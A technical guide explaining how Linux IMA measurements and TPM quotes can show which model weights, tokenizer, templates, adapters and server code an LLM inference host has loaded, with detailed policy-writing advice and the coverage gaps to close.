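# Measuring AI model weights and inference software with Linux IMA

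## What IMA records, and what holds the record in place

The Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) is a Linux kernel subsystem that computes cryptographic hashes of files as programs open or execute them, and appends each hash to a list. A security chip signs a short summary of that list, so someone outside the machine can check which file contents the machine has loaded since it started. The mechanism works for programs, libraries, and the files that hold a large language model.

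Someone who sends a prompt to a hosted model cannot see which weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) produced the reply, or which server program ran them. The operator can state a model name, but a modified server can return the same name. Sailer, Zhang and colleagues posed this problem for remote systems in general in *Design and Implementation of a TCG-based Integrity Measurement Architecture* (2004). A program's report about itself cannot be trusted, because whoever altered the program can also alter the report. The same is true of the kernel and firmware underneath. Verification therefore has to start from a component that the operator cannot rewrite.

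IMA addresses one part of the user's question, which is what files a given machine's kernel has read and exactly what those files contained. It does not link a particular reply to a particular file or cover changes to the weights in memory after loading.

Sailer and three colleagues at IBM built the original IMA on Linux 2.6.5 with about 4,000 lines of changes, and tried it on a web server. Mainline Linux has included IMA since version 2.6.30. Two of their design choices matter for models. They hashed whole files, whereas a rival system, Terra, hashed disk blocks and produced about 20 MB of hashes for a 4 GB partition, which a verifier could hardly interpret. They also separated data with a predictable correct value, which a verifier can treat like code, from data such as client requests, whose correct hash nobody can know in advance. Model weights belong with the predictable data, since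 the publisher fixes their bytes once, while prompts belong with the client requests.

### The example host

The example throughout is one machine running a model with 70 billion parameters. At 16 bits (2 bytes) each, the weights take up 140 GB. They are stored in 30 files of about 4.7 GB under `/srv/models/chat-70b/`, alongside a tokenizer file (the table that turns text into the numbered tokens a model works on) and a few small configuration files. A Python inference server loads the weights and answers requests. It needs an interpreter, its own source files and many compiled libraries. Where model size makes a difference, the example is a 1 TB model instead.

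### From a file to a record

A cryptographic hash function turns input of any length into a short, fixed-length value called a digest, which is 32 bytes for SHA-256. Flipping one bit in a 4.7 GB weight file changes the digest completely, and nobody knows a feasible way to build two files with the same SHA-256 digest, so the digest identifies the file's content. It doesn't show what the model does, so it is useful only to someone who already has a reference value, the digest expected for a known file.

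When a file access matches a rule in IMA's policy, the kernel hashes the file, appends a record to the measurement list and passes a hash of the record to the security chip. If the list already contains an identical record, the kernel adds nothing. Administrators can read the list as text in `/sys/kernel/security/integrity/ima/ascii_runtime_measurements`, and a binary version sits beside it. A record for the seventh weight file might look like this, with invented and shortened digests:

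```
10 7c1e…04ab ima-ng sha256:9f3b…e21d /srv/models/chat-70b/model-00007-of-00030.safetensors
```

The kernel document *dm-ima* sets out the order of the columns.

| Field | In the example | Content |
|---|---|---|
| PCR index | `10` | The register in the security chip that goes with this record; 10 is the default |
| Template hash | `7c1e…04ab` | A hash over the file digest and the path together |
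| Template name | `ima-ng` | The format of the record |
| File digest | `sha256:9f3b…e21d` | The hash algorithm and the digest of the whole file |
| Path | `/srv/models/…` | The path by which the kernel reached the file |

According to the Linux kernel documentation's *IMA Template Management Mechanism*, the default template, `ima-ng`, contains only the digest and the name. Other templates add a signature or mark whether the digest is an ordinary one or comes from fs-verity.

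The line contains two hashes that are easy to confuse. A verifier compares the file digest with the reference value for weight file 7. The template hash protects the record itself. It covers the path as well as the digest, so the same weights under another name have the same file digest but a different template hash. The path is less trustworthy than the digest because it may go through a link, as *IMA Event Log* in the IMA documentation notes, and so may not be the file's actual location.

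The record takes 140 bytes in binary form. The digest field takes 44 bytes (a 4-byte length, the string `sha256:` with a terminating zero byte, and 32 bytes of digest), the path takes 58, and the headers take the rest. Together, the 30 weight files add about 4 kB to the list.

An all-zero template hash marks a violation, which means the kernel could not guarantee that the measurement was accurate, for example because one process had the file open for writing while another was reading it.

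### How a register protects the list

The list lives in ordinary kernel memory, and the host hands it over as an ordinary file. Anyone who controls the host could edit it on the way out. The protection comes from the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a chip separate from the main processor that holds signing keys and a set of Platform Configuration Registers (PCRs). Software cannot write a chosen value into the PCR that IMA uses. A reboot sets it to zero, and after that the only available operation is to extend it:

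PCR_new = H(PCR_old || digest)

H is the hash function and || means that the two values are joined end to end. For IMA the digest in this formula is the template hash of the new record. Take a list with three records, whose template hashes are t1, t2 and t3:

```
P0 = 000…000                     after reboot
P1 = H(P0 || t1)                 boot_aggregate
P2 = H(P1 || t2)                 tokenizer.json
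P3 = H(P2 || t3)                 model-00001-of-00030.safetensors
```

The TPM ends up holding only P3. A verifier who receives the three records recomputes each template hash from the digest and path, then starts from zero and repeats the same steps. If the result equals P3, the list is the one the kernel built.

An example with small numbers shows why editing the records fails. Suppose H is the toy rule "seven times the old value plus the new one, remainder after division by 101", and the template hashes are 12, 45 and 30. The register goes from 0 to 12, then 28, then 24. If an operator deletes the tokenizer record, recomputing the final value gives 13 instead of 24. Swapping the last two records gives 35, and changing 45 to 46 gives 31. With the toy rule, the operator could easily work out a forged third value that brings the result back to 24. The protection depends on the fact that nobody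 knows how to do this with SHA-256.

Sailer and colleagues had the kernel extend the register before the measured file could affect the system. A malicious program that the policy covers is therefore already recorded in the register when it gains control. It can add further records but cannot remove its own.

A TPM has several banks of PCRs, one per hash algorithm, but the template hash in the traditional list file is always a 20-byte SHA-1 value, whatever algorithm the kernel used for the file digest. Current kernels extend the SHA-256 bank with a SHA-256 hash of the same record data, while older ones used the SHA-1 value padded with twelve zero bytes. A SHA-256 replay that uses the template hashes straight from the file's second column will therefore produce a mismatch even on a host that hasn't been tampered with. According to the IMA documentation, kernels since a release in the 6.10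 series also provide one list file per allocated bank, with the algorithm in the file name.

### The boot_aggregate record and the quote

A correct replay proves little if the kernel that wrote the list had been tampered with. Measured boot covers the time before IMA starts. Each stage hashes the next and extends the result into a PCR before handing over control, from the firmware to the boot loader to the kernel. IMA then hashes those PCR values together and stores the result as the first record in its list, named `boot_aggregate`, which links the startup log to the measurement list.

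IMA's boot aggregate always includes PCRs 0 to 7. A change to the Linux kernel's *ima* code added PCRs 8 and 9, but only for hash algorithms other than SHA-1. These two registers typically hold the measurements of the kernel command line and the kernel image. A host that still uses SHA-1 for the aggregate leaves them out, so a verifier has to get their values some other way.

A TPM quote, a signed statement of the current PCR values, carries the register value to the verifier in a form that the operator cannot forge. In the exchange that Sailer and colleagues laid out, the verifier sends a fresh random number, the nonce. The TPM signs the PCR values together with the nonce, using a key that never leaves the chip unprotected, and the host returns this quote along with the measurement list. The verifier checks the key's certificate, the signature and the nonce, then replays the list and compares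 the result with the signed value.

Each element blocks a specific way of cheating. The nonce stops an operator from sending an old quote taken before a model swap. The certificate ties the key to one TPM, which matters if an operator with a hundred hosts tries to pass off a quote from a clean host as a quote from another. The user still needs to know that the quoted machine is the one answering. Sailer and colleagues proposed linking the quote's certificate to the one the server presents when it opens an encrypted connection.

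The TPM signs the PCR value but doesn't receive the measurement list. The kernel appends each record to the list before extending the PCR, so a list that the host reads after taking the quote may include a few records that the quote doesn't cover. The IMA documentation advises verifiers to replay the list until the computed value matches the quoted one and to ignore the remaining records.

### Measuring, appraising and auditing

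IMA can do three things with a file's hash, depending on the policy rule. The IMA documentation's *IMA and EVM Concepts* treats them as separate features, and confusing them leads to wrong expectations. Suppose someone with administrator rights replaces weight file 7 on the example host with a fine-tuned version.

Under a `measure` rule, the kernel hashes the new file, adds a record, and lets the server open it. Measuring doesn't block access, so the server starts and answers requests as usual. A verifier can detect the swap only by fetching the list and noticing a digest that matches no reference value. Sailer and colleagues chose this design, arguing that each remote party has its own requirements and a host cannot enforce all of them at boot.

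An `appraise` rule makes the kernel compare the file with a hash or signature in `security.ima`, an extended attribute that the filesystem keeps with the file as metadata. If the check fails, the server gets "Permission denied". The check needs neither a TPM nor a verifier, but for the same reason it gives a remote user no evidence. With a plain hash, the kernel updates the attribute after a write that the policy covers, so a replaced weight file can pass the next check. A signature protects against replacement better, provided that the private key is not on the machine.

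An `audit` rule records the file's digest in the system's audit log, along with the user, process and command that opened the file. This helps an administrator find out how the fine-tuned file got loaded. The rule doesn't block access to the file or add anything to the PCR.

A host can use all three on the same file. Only measuring bears directly on the remote user's question, although a record of weights that also passed a signature check gives the user more reason to trust the operator's procedures.

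### What the chain rests on

The quote proves that the list is the one the kernel extended into the TPM, but the list's accuracy depends on the kernel. Mao and Chang (2025) point out in *PDRIMA* that IMA and a long line of extensions to it all assume a correct kernel and inherit its weaknesses. An attacker who takes over the running kernel can record the reference digest of the advertised model while loading a different one. Records from before the takeover stay in the register, so an attack that began with a malicious kernel module leaves a trace if the policy measures modules. An exploit that works purely in memory leaves no such trace, and the IMA documentation puts such attacks outside IMA's scope.

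A normal reboot clears the PCR and starts a new list. Kexec starts a new kernel without going through the firmware, so the PCR keeps its old value and the verifier also needs the records from before the switch. If the host has not carried them over, the replay fails.

On a physical server, the anchor is usually a TPM chip. Sailer and colleagues assumed that the chip works to specification and that nobody attacks the hardware directly. An operator who owns the building can break that assumption more easily than a remote intruder can.

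Rented virtual machines have no TPM chip of their own, so many cloud providers supply a virtual TPM in software. When that software runs on the host, the user has to trust the provider not to tamper with it. *Remote attestation of SEV-SNP confidential VMs using e-vTPMs* (Narayanan, Almási and colleagues, 2023) describes a virtual TPM that runs inside a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the processor encrypts against the host. It uses AMD's SEV-SNP technology and runs at a higher privilege level than the guest's own kernel, so neither the provider nor a compromised guest can alter its registers. The processor signs a report containing a digest of the virtual TPM's public key, which lets a verifier trace a quote back to AMD's hardware.

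IMA can also use measurement registers in the processor instead of a TPM. Intel's *Runtime Integrity Measurement and Attestation in a Trust Domain* describes this for TDX, Intel's form of confidential virtual machine. Each TDX machine has four such registers, which use the same extend operation as a TPM and accept only SHA-384 hashes. Intel had to add a function to IMA to use them, and warns that the code may not make it into mainline Linux. A virtual TPM inside the confidential machine looks easier for most operators, since IMA then runs unmodified.

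### When IMA finds no TPM

If IMA finds no TPM at startup, it still hashes files and adds records to its list. The startup code in *ima_init.c* (Sailer, van Doorn and Zohar) logs "No TPM chip found, activating TPM-bypass!" and leaves the digest in the first record, `boot_aggregate`, at zero. The rest of the list looks normal, but no TPM register backs it, so the operator could send a verifier any list.

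This can happen on a machine that does have a TPM. IMA looks for the chip once, early in startup, and some TPM drivers are not ready by then. McDowell, reviewing a patch for the problem on a kernel mailing list, reported it on an NVIDIA GB200 system, the kind of hardware that serves large models. The TPM appears a moment later and works for every other purpose, so the host can produce a valid quote even though PCR 10 is still zero.

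The Linux kernel's commit log for 4 August 2026 contains a remedy, a build option named `IMA_INIT_LATE_SYNC` that starts IMA slightly later. With the option on, IMA may miss files that some built-in drivers load before it starts. A companion change therefore gives the `boot_aggregate` record a different name, so that a verifier can tell a late start from a normal one. On kernels without the option, an administrator should check the kernel log for the bypass message and the first record for a row of zeros before relying on later records.

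## Which files make up a served model, and where the kernel sees them

A served model needs many files besides its weights. *The Invisible Attack Surface*, Cherukuri's talk on verifying inference servers, lists GPU drivers, NVIDIA's CUDA and NCCL libraries, the PyTorch framework, tokenizers and adapters among the layers of a typical deployment. A change in any of them can alter the model's replies, and they reach memory in different ways.

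IMA acts only when the kernel calls it. The points where the kernel does so are called hooks, and a policy rule specifies a hook with `func=`. The policy description in the Linux kernel (2008) lists 13 hooks, and five of them cover almost everything on the example host. BPRM_CHECK applies when a process starts a program, MMAP_CHECK when a process maps a file into memory as executable code, and FILE_CHECK when a process opens a file. MODULE_CHECK applies when the kernel loads a driver module, and FIRMWARE_CHECK when it loads the firmware for a device.

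| Item | Typical files | Hook |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 30 `.safetensors` files, or `.gguf` files for llama.cpp | FILE_CHECK |
| Model configuration | `config.json`, `generation_config.json`, the index of weight files | FILE_CHECK |
| Tokenizer | `tokenizer.json`, `tokenizer_config.json` | FILE_CHECK |
| Chat template | `chat_template.jinja`, or a field in the tokenizer configuration | FILE_CHECK |
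| Adapters | `adapter_model.safetensors`, `adapter_config.json` | FILE_CHECK |
| Server settings | A YAML file, the service definition | FILE_CHECK |
| Python code | `.py` source and `.pyc` bytecode | FILE_CHECK; BPRM_CHECK only in special cases |
| Server program | `/usr/bin/python3`, or `llama-server` | BPRM_CHECK |
| Shared libraries | The C library, CUDA, NCCL, PyTorch, compiled Python extensions | MMAP_CHECK |
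| GPU driver | `nvidia.ko` and related modules | MODULE_CHECK |
| GPU firmware | Files under `/lib/firmware` | FIRMWARE_CHECK |

Inference servers usually map weight files into memory, but not as executable code, so MMAP_CHECK doesn't apply and only FILE_CHECK can measure them. The default policy is a poor fit because it applies FILE_CHECK only to files that root opens for reading. If the example server runs under its own account, as services normally should, the measurement list will contain the interpreter, the libraries and the GPU driver but none of the 30 weight files.

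A record in the default format doesn't show which hook produced it or which process opened the file. If an administrator runs `sha256sum` on the weight files as root under the default policy, the list gains the same 30 records as if a server had loaded them. A rule limited to the server's account excludes reads by other accounts, but an administrator can still run commands under that account.

Many distributions compress driver modules, which affects what IMA measures. When the kernel decompresses a module, IMA hashes the compressed data, according to a November 2025 change in the Linux kernel's commit log, so the reference value has to come from the compressed file on disk. When a user-space tool decompresses the module and passes the bytes to the kernel from memory, MODULE_CHECK has no file to hash, and the only possible record is a FILE_CHECK entry from when the tool read the module. Firmware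 in the GPU's flash memory doesn't go through the kernel's loader and leaves no record.

### The interpreter and the code it runs

The record for `/usr/bin/python3` identifies a general-purpose program that is the same on a web server and an inference host. The machine's behavior depends on the source files that Python reads afterwards. If someone adds a few lines to the server's source that send every tenth request to a cheaper model elsewhere, the digests of the interpreter, the libraries and the weights all stay the same.

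How much BPRM_CHECK adds depends on how the server starts. The `vllm serve` command, which starts the open-source server vLLM, normally runs a short launcher script whose first line names the interpreter. Zohar and Sassu (2024), in *[PATCH v23 8/8] ima*, explain that the kernel calls the hook once for the script and once for the interpreter, and that IMA measures both. Python then opens the modules it imports as ordinary files, so BPRM_CHECK does not measure them. The documentation for SGLang, another open-source Python server, uses `python -m sglang.launch_server`. With this command the kernel executes only the interpreter, so BPRM_CHECK records no SGLang code.

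A newer mechanism lets an interpreter report its scripts to the kernel. The interpreter opens the file and then calls `execveat`, the system call for running a program, with a flag named `AT_EXECVE_CHECK`. The kernel performs the checks it would normally make before running the file and returns the result without running it. The patch by Zohar and Sassu connects IMA to this call through the `bprm_creds_for_exec` hook, so that a BPRM_CHECK rule also covers a script started as `sh script.sh`. Torvalds merged the flag in January 2025 for Linux 6.14, according to the Linux kernel's *History log of /linux/Documentation/userspace-api/check_exec.rst*.

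The Linux kernel's *Executability check* (2024) advises interpreters to make the call on the file they have already opened, not on its path, so that nobody can swap the file between the check and the read. It also lists Python on a server as a case where the interpreter should adopt the mechanism, which has no effect on Python scripts until Python does so. Huang (2025), in *[PATCH v2 1/2] ipe*, which adds the same check to a different kernel security module, still describes the call as something interpreters need to add. An administrator can test a particular Python build by loading a policy with only a BPRM_CHECK rule, running `python3 test.py`, and looking for the script in the measurement list.

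Even if an interpreter makes the call, IMA may not measure imported modules. Python packages normally install their modules without execute permission, and the kernel rejects the check for such files before IMA measures anything.

For now, FILE_CHECK is the practical way to cover Python code, but bytecode complicates the measurements. On the first import, Python compiles a module and saves the result as a `.pyc` file in `__pycache__`. At later starts it compares the source file's modification time and size with the values stored in the `.pyc`, and if they match it opens only the `.pyc`. The measurement list therefore contains source files after the first start but bytecode after a reboot. A verifier with reference values only for `.py` files would recognise almost nothing in the second list. Measuring bytecode also matters for security, because an altered `.pyc` with the right time and size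 in its header runs in place of a clean source file.

Each `.pyc` stores its source file's modification time, so digests also differ between hosts that installed the same package at different times. The simplest remedy is to compile everything once while building the system image, copy that image to every host, and keep the package directories read-only. Python can also store a hash of the source instead of its modification time, which removes one cause of differences between separate builds.

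### Small files that change the model's behaviour

The weight digests identify the largest part of the model, but changing a few kilobytes elsewhere can also change its responses. For example, the chat template is a short program that turns a conversation into the single text the model reads, with markers for each speaker's turn. Someone who edits the template can add an instruction to every conversation, such as to recommend one company's products, without the user seeing it.

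The tokenizer is just as sensitive. In a vocabulary where "safe" and "unsafe" are one token each, someone could swap their IDs in `tokenizer.json`. A user who asks whether two medicines are safe together would then get an answer to the opposite question, even though all 30 weight files still match their expected hashes.

An adapter changes the weights themselves without touching their files. The common kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), stores two thin matrices for each large weight matrix that it modifies. The server computes

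W' = W + s·B·A

where W is the original matrix, B and A are the thin ones, and s is a scaling factor. If W has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, it contains about 67 million numbers. With a rank of 16, B and A together contain 262,144, or 0.4 percent as many. An adapter that modifies one such matrix in each of 80 layers takes about 42 MB at 16 bits per number. That is enough to retrain the model's manners or its refusals, next to 140 GB of weights that match their reference values exactly.

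The inference engine llama.cpp is written in C++ and includes a server program, *llama-server*. Debian's manual for the server lists another kind of file, the control vector, which shifts the model's internal activations in a chosen range of layers. Command-line options set the scale of an adapter or a control vector. IMA's measurement list shows that the server opened the adapter file, but it doesn't include the scale, so it doesn't show how strongly the server applied the adapter.

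The file format affects how many records a verifier has to check. Safetensors files contain only named arrays of numbers, so the tokenizer and chat template are in separate files. GGUF, llama.cpp's format, normally puts the weights, tokenizer data and chat template in one file, so one digest covers them all. A server option can still override the embedded values, as in an example in Debian's manual that switches off the token marking the start of a text.

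Configuration files can change the output too. By default, vLLM reads generation settings from the model's directory, and these can limit the length of every reply. With `--trust-remote-code`, which is off by default, it also runs Python code from that directory.

A policy that covers only the known files would miss an adapter in another directory. It is safer to measure every file the server's account opens and have the verifier flag any record it doesn't expect, including one for an unfamiliar adapter.

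### How the servers load weights

FILE_CHECK can record the weights only if the server opens them as local files. All three servers do so by default when the operator gives them a local path, but the first two can also load weights from elsewhere.

| Server | Default for local weights | Loading without a local weight file |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM | `auto`: safetensors, otherwise PyTorch `.bin`; maps safetensors into memory | `runai_streamer` with a cloud storage address; some other loaders, depending on their settings |
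| SGLang | `auto`: the same order of formats; maps safetensors into memory | Cloud storage addresses, `remote`, `remote_instance` |
| llama.cpp | GGUF; loading mode `auto` or `mmap`, depending on the version | Downloads go to a local cache first |

Debian's llama.cpp manual lists `mmap` as the default for the `--load-mode` option. Mozilla.ai packages llama.cpp as llamafile, and its *CLI Arguments and Flags* lists the default as `auto`. It also reports that llama.cpp build b11100 removed the older separate flags such as `--no-mmap`, so a start script from an older guide may fail on a current build. The server opens the file in every load mode, but the policy needs to address direct I/O (`dio` in llama.cpp) separately.

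Both vLLM and SGLang's *Model Loading* guide describe automatic format selection as falling back to `.bin` files in PyTorch's older format if the safetensors files are missing. That format uses Python's pickle mechanism, which can run code during loading unless the loader restricts it. Operators can avoid the fallback by explicitly setting the format to `safetensors`.

Some loaders read files that the model's publisher never released. vLLM's `npcache` stores a converted copy of the weights to speed up later starts, and `sharded_state` expects weights already split for the available GPUs. IMA records the converted files correctly, but their digests don't match any on the publisher's page. Unless the operator makes the conversion reproducible, the verifier has to trust the operator's claim that the converted files contain the same numbers. vLLM's current list of load formats no longer includes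 `gguf`, which was in vLLM 0.21.0, though plugins can add formats.

If the operator gives vLLM a model name instead of a path, vLLM downloads the files to the cache directory for Hugging Face, the main public host for models. This cache stores content under long hexadecimal names and adds readable names as links, so the path in an IMA record may not mention `model-00007`. llama-server, if given only a repository name, selects a version compressed to about 4 bits per weight when the repository has one. The record would show this, because the compressed file's digest differs from that of the 16-bit original.

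### Content that arrives without a file record

Weights streamed from cloud storage are the largest gap in IMA's coverage. vLLM's *Loading models with Run:ai Model Streamer* describes a loader that reads tensors from Amazon, Google or Microsoft storage into a buffer in main memory and then passes them to the GPU. The weights reach the kernel as network traffic rather than as a file, so IMA has nothing to hash. The example host could serve all 140 GB this way, and IMA would not record any of the weights.

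SGLang selects the streamer when the model path starts with `s3://`, `gs://` or `az://`, even if the command line has no loading option. Someone reviewing the host should therefore check the model path as well as `--load-format`.

The operator can fix this by copying the weights to a measured local filesystem and starting the server from there. Over a 25 Gbit/s link at full speed, the copy takes about 45 seconds for the 140 GB model and a little over five minutes for a 1 TB model. The operator can still use the fast loader, because it also accepts a local directory. The copy should not go to a memory-backed filesystem such as `/dev/shm`, because the default policy excludes tmpfs.

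Mounting the storage bucket as a directory, instead of copying the files from it, gives weaker evidence. Such mounts usually rely on FUSE, which lets an ordinary program act as a filesystem. IMA still hashes the files the server opens, but the FUSE program supplies the bytes for each read and could later give the server different content from what IMA hashed.

SGLang's `remote_instance` format copies weights over the network from another running server, so the receiving host has no weight files to measure. A verifier would also need the sending host's measurement list, and evidence that the two hosts were connected and that nothing altered the weights in the sender's memory. Loading from a local copy on each host is much easier to check. The `--custom-weight-loader` option calls a Python function that the operator chooses, which can fetch weights from anywhere. Unexpected use of this option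 is a reason to distrust the rest of the measurement list.

IMA does not measure anonymous memory, which has no file behind it, even when it contains program code. A measured program can receive code over a socket, write it into such memory and run it. Security modules such as SELinux can forbid executable anonymous memory, but software that compiles code while running often needs it, so an operator has to test the rule with the actual server. Weights can also change in memory for ordinary reasons. SGLang's *Server Arguments* explains how to convert a 16-bit model to 8 bits during loading with `--quantization fp8`. The GPU then computes with less precise numbers, although the digests of the weight files have not changed.

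Inference servers also compile some of their GPU kernels (small programs for the graphics processor, unrelated to the Linux kernel) after they start. The first run compiles them in memory from source code that FILE_CHECK can cover, and the compiler usually saves the result for later runs. SGLang's documentation gives `/tmp/torchinductor_root` as the default location for PyTorch's compiler, and on many systems `/tmp` is a tmpfs. Anyone who can alter the saved files can change the model's computations on the next start. An operator can fill this cache while building the system image, put it on a measured read-only filesystem, and set `TORCHINDUCTOR_CACHE_DIR` to its path. The reference values then apply only to one combination of GPU model and software versions. The operator can also run the server without compilation, but inference is then slower. The digests of the CUDA and PyTorch libraries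 already cover the GPU kernels that come precompiled inside them.

BPRM_CHECK hashes only the program file, so it doesn't cover the command-line flags and environment variables passed to the program when it starts. In vLLM, flags can replace values in the model's configuration, load adapters, and set the model name that the server reports to clients. According to Red Hat's *vLLM server arguments*, the chat template can be a file path or the template text itself, so an operator can supply a different template without using a file. Another vLLM flag, off by default, lets clients send a template with each request. llama-server accepts many of its options through environment variables, including `LLAMA_ARG_MODEL` for the model path.

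Some environment variables leave an indirect trace. `LD_PRELOAD` makes a program load an additional library, and MMAP_CHECK records that library but not the variable itself. `PYTHONPATH` changes where Python looks for modules, and FILE_CHECK can record the modules Python finds there. Changing a numerical setting leaves no such trace.

Despite their names, the KEXEC_CMDLINE and CRITICAL_DATA hooks cannot measure an inference server's command line or settings. KEXEC_CMDLINE covers only the command line of a new Linux kernel, and CRITICAL_DATA covers only data that parts of the kernel submit to IMA.

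An operator can move the settings into files. vLLM accepts a YAML file through `--config`, and a short executable script can clear the environment, set the few variables the server needs and start it with fixed options. IMA can record both files, but someone could still start the server again by hand with different flags. To make that harder, the operator can remove interactive access to the server's account. The launcher can also write the complete command line and environment to a file on a measured filesystem, then read it back before starting the server. If the file contains no timestamps or other changing values, its digest is the same at every normal start, and a verifier can treat it like any other reference value.

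## Writing, loading and testing the policy

An IMA policy is a text with one rule per line. A rule begins with an action. The conditions after it narrow down which file accesses it applies to, and options can change how IMA carries out the action. This rule measures every file that the account with user ID 990 opens for reading only:

```
measure func=FILE_CHECK mask=MAY_READ uid=990
```

Besides `measure`, `appraise` and `audit`, the IMA documentation's *Policy Syntax* lists `hash`, which stores a file's digest in its metadata for later appraisal. Putting `dont_` in front of an action turns it into an exclusion. The documentation still says that `dont_audit` doesn't exist, but kernel developers added it in October 2025.

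| What the rule tests or sets | Keywords |
|---|---|
| The hook and the kind of access | `func`, `mask` |
| The process | `uid`, `euid`, `gid`, `egid`, `subj_user`, `subj_role`, `subj_type` |
| The file | `fowner`, `fgroup`, `obj_user`, `obj_role`, `obj_type` |
| The filesystem | `fsmagic`, `fsname`, `fs_subtype`, `fsuuid` |
| Options for measuring | `template`, `pcr`, `digest_type`, `permit_directio` |

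A rule applies only if all its conditions hold. The grammar has no "or", so covering two accounts requires two rules. It also has no "not", so an exception requires a `dont_` rule earlier in the policy.

### How the kernel picks a rule

For each access, the kernel goes through the rules from the top and takes the first match for measuring. It does the same separately for appraising and auditing, so a `dont_measure` rule doesn't stop IMA from checking a signature. Suppose a policy has these two lines:

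```
measure func=FILE_CHECK uid=990
dont_measure fsmagic=0x9fa0
```

The number 0x9fa0 identifies `/proc`, whose files the kernel generates when a program reads them. When the server opens `/proc/meminfo`, the first line matches and IMA adds a record. The record is useless because such files have a nominal size of zero, so IMA hashes an empty input. With the lines in the opposite order, the exclusion matches first and IMA adds no record.

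Horn (2025), in *[PATCH 0/2] ima*, tested the same pattern with auditing. The first line of his two-line policy excluded sshfs, a kind of FUSE filesystem, and the second audited programs run from any FUSE filesystem. A program run from a mounted zip archive produced an audit entry, but one run from sshfs did not.

The order of `measure` rules matters only if their options differ. A rule with its own `template=` or `pcr=` has to come before any general rule that matches the same files.

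The `mask` condition has two easily confused forms. The kernel represents an access as a sum of bits, with 4 for reading, 2 for writing and 1 for executing. `mask=MAY_READ` matches only if the sum is exactly 4, while `mask=^MAY_READ` matches any sum that includes the read bit. In Python, `open(path, "rb")` gives 4, so both forms match. `open(path, "r+b")` opens the file for reading and writing, which gives 6, so only `mask=^MAY_READ` matches. NumPy's `memmap` function opens files in `r+` mode by default, so a `mask=MAY_READ` rule would not match if a server used it to load a converted weight array from a directory the server can write to.

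The IMA documentation describes `mask` as legal only with FILE_CHECK, but the built-in rules in the kernel source file *ima policy* combine `mask=MAY_EXEC` with BPRM_CHECK and MMAP_CHECK.

### Selecting files without a path

IMA has no condition that tests a path, because a path is not a fixed property of a file. The policy for the example host therefore cannot include a rule to measure everything under `/srv/models`. The same weight file may be reachable through a hard link, a second mount or a container's own directory tree, and an operator could get around a path rule by mounting the directory somewhere else. The lack of a path condition is the main problem in designing a policy for model files, and the administrator has to give the files some other property that the kernel can test.

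| Condition | What it selects | How a weight file can escape it |
|---|---|---|
| `fsuuid=` | Files on one particular filesystem | Someone stores it on another filesystem |
| `fsname=` | Files on all filesystems of one type, such as XFS | Someone stores it on another type |
| `fowner=`, `fgroup=` | Files with a given owner or group | A copy made by root belongs to root |
| `obj_type=` (SELinux) | Files with a given label | A moved file keeps its old label |
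| `fs_subtype=` | One kind of FUSE filesystem | The FUSE program reports another name |
| `uid=`, `subj_type=` | Everything a given account or SELinux domain opens | The server runs under another account or domain |

A dedicated filesystem is the most dependable of these for a model directory. The administrator puts `/srv/models` on its own volume, finds the volume's UUID with `blkid`, and writes it into the rule. Every file on the volume then matches, regardless of who downloaded it or who reads it. The volume can also be mounted read-only, which prevents the `r+` problem. `mkfs.ext4 -U` sets a chosen UUID when creating the filesystem, so hosts built from one image can share the same policy.

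The rule does not work properly with two storage layouts. The first is Btrfs subvolumes, which look like separate filesystems but share one UUID, so the rule cannot select only the subvolume that holds the models. The second is a container image that includes the weights. The server reaches those weights through overlayfs, which combines image layers into one tree and has a different identity from the disk underneath. If the operator instead mounts the host's `/srv/models` into the container, the files stay on the same filesystem and the rule still matches.

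If the model volume is the only XFS filesystem on the host, selecting it by type with `fsname=xfs` is simpler than using its UUID. If someone later adds a second XFS disk, the rule will also match files on that disk, such as logs.

A policy rule can select model files by owner, which works on any filesystem and needs no repartitioning. An administrator can create an account that owns only model files and put its user ID in the rule's `fowner=` condition. If the administrator later downloads a new version as root and forgets to run `chown`, the rule won't match the new files, and no error message will appear.

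SELinux labels come closest to a path rule. SELinux has a table that assigns labels to directory trees, so an administrator can define a type for model files, assign it to `/srv/models`, and select it with `obj_type=`. But SELinux attaches the label to the file itself, so a file moved in from a home directory with `mv` keeps its old label until it is relabelled. Smack, a simpler labelling module, uses `obj_user=` and `subj_user=` for its labels. By default, Debian and Ubuntu use AppArmor, which doesn't label files.

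Label rules also depend on the label policy being loaded and unchanged. According to a fix to *ima policy*, the kernel used to treat a label rule as a match while SELinux was reloading its policy, so IMA measured extra files. That fix could crash the kernel, and developers repaired it in June 2024. An old distribution kernel may have either fault.

The `fs_subtype` condition dates from October 2025 and distinguishes between FUSE filesystems. All of them have the type `fuse`, but most also report a subtype, which `findmnt` prints after a dot, as in `fuse.sshfs`. In the code of *[PATCH 2/2] ima* (2025), a filesystem that reports no subtype never matches the condition. The FUSE program sets its own subtype, so a program that sets it to `sshfs` would escape Horn's example policy. For model files it is safer to measure everything with `fsname=fuse` and use the subtype only to make exceptions,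 on a host where ordinary accounts cannot mount FUSE filesystems.

An operator can avoid a rule based on any of the file properties by putting different weights somewhere the rule doesn't cover. A condition on the reading process applies wherever the weights are stored. The example policy therefore uses both, with one rule for the model volume and another for the server's account.

### Where the built-in policy falls short

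The boot parameter `ima_policy=tcb` activates a set of rules compiled into the kernel. "TCB" stands for trusted computing base, the software a system's security depends on. *IMA Policy*, in the IMA documentation, lists all the rules. After a series of exclusions, they measure all programs, all files mapped as executable code, driver modules, firmware and new IMA policies. Two `FILE_CHECK` rules with `mask=^MAY_READ` cover ordinary file opens. One requires `euid=0` and the other `uid=0`, so they apply only to opens by root.

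The restriction made sense for ordinary servers, where root reads the configuration and other accounts mostly read user data. On an inference server, however, an unprivileged account reads the most important input, the weights.

Containers make the result harder to predict because the kernel compares the user ID on the host, which may differ from the one inside the container. If a server runs as root in a container without a user namespace, it is also root on the host, and the built-in policy measures its weights. Rootless Podman maps root in the same image to an ordinary host account, so the weights do not appear in the measurement list.

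The older parameter `ima_tcb`, now deprecated, uses `mask=MAY_READ` and so also misses files that root opens for reading and writing.

The second gap is tmpfs, the memory-backed filesystem behind `/dev/shm` and often `/tmp`. Until January 2025 the built-in policy excluded it from every hook. Zohar then narrowed the exclusion to FILE_CHECK:

```
before:  dont_measure fsmagic=0x01021994
after:   dont_measure fsmagic=0x01021994 func=FILE_CHECK
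```

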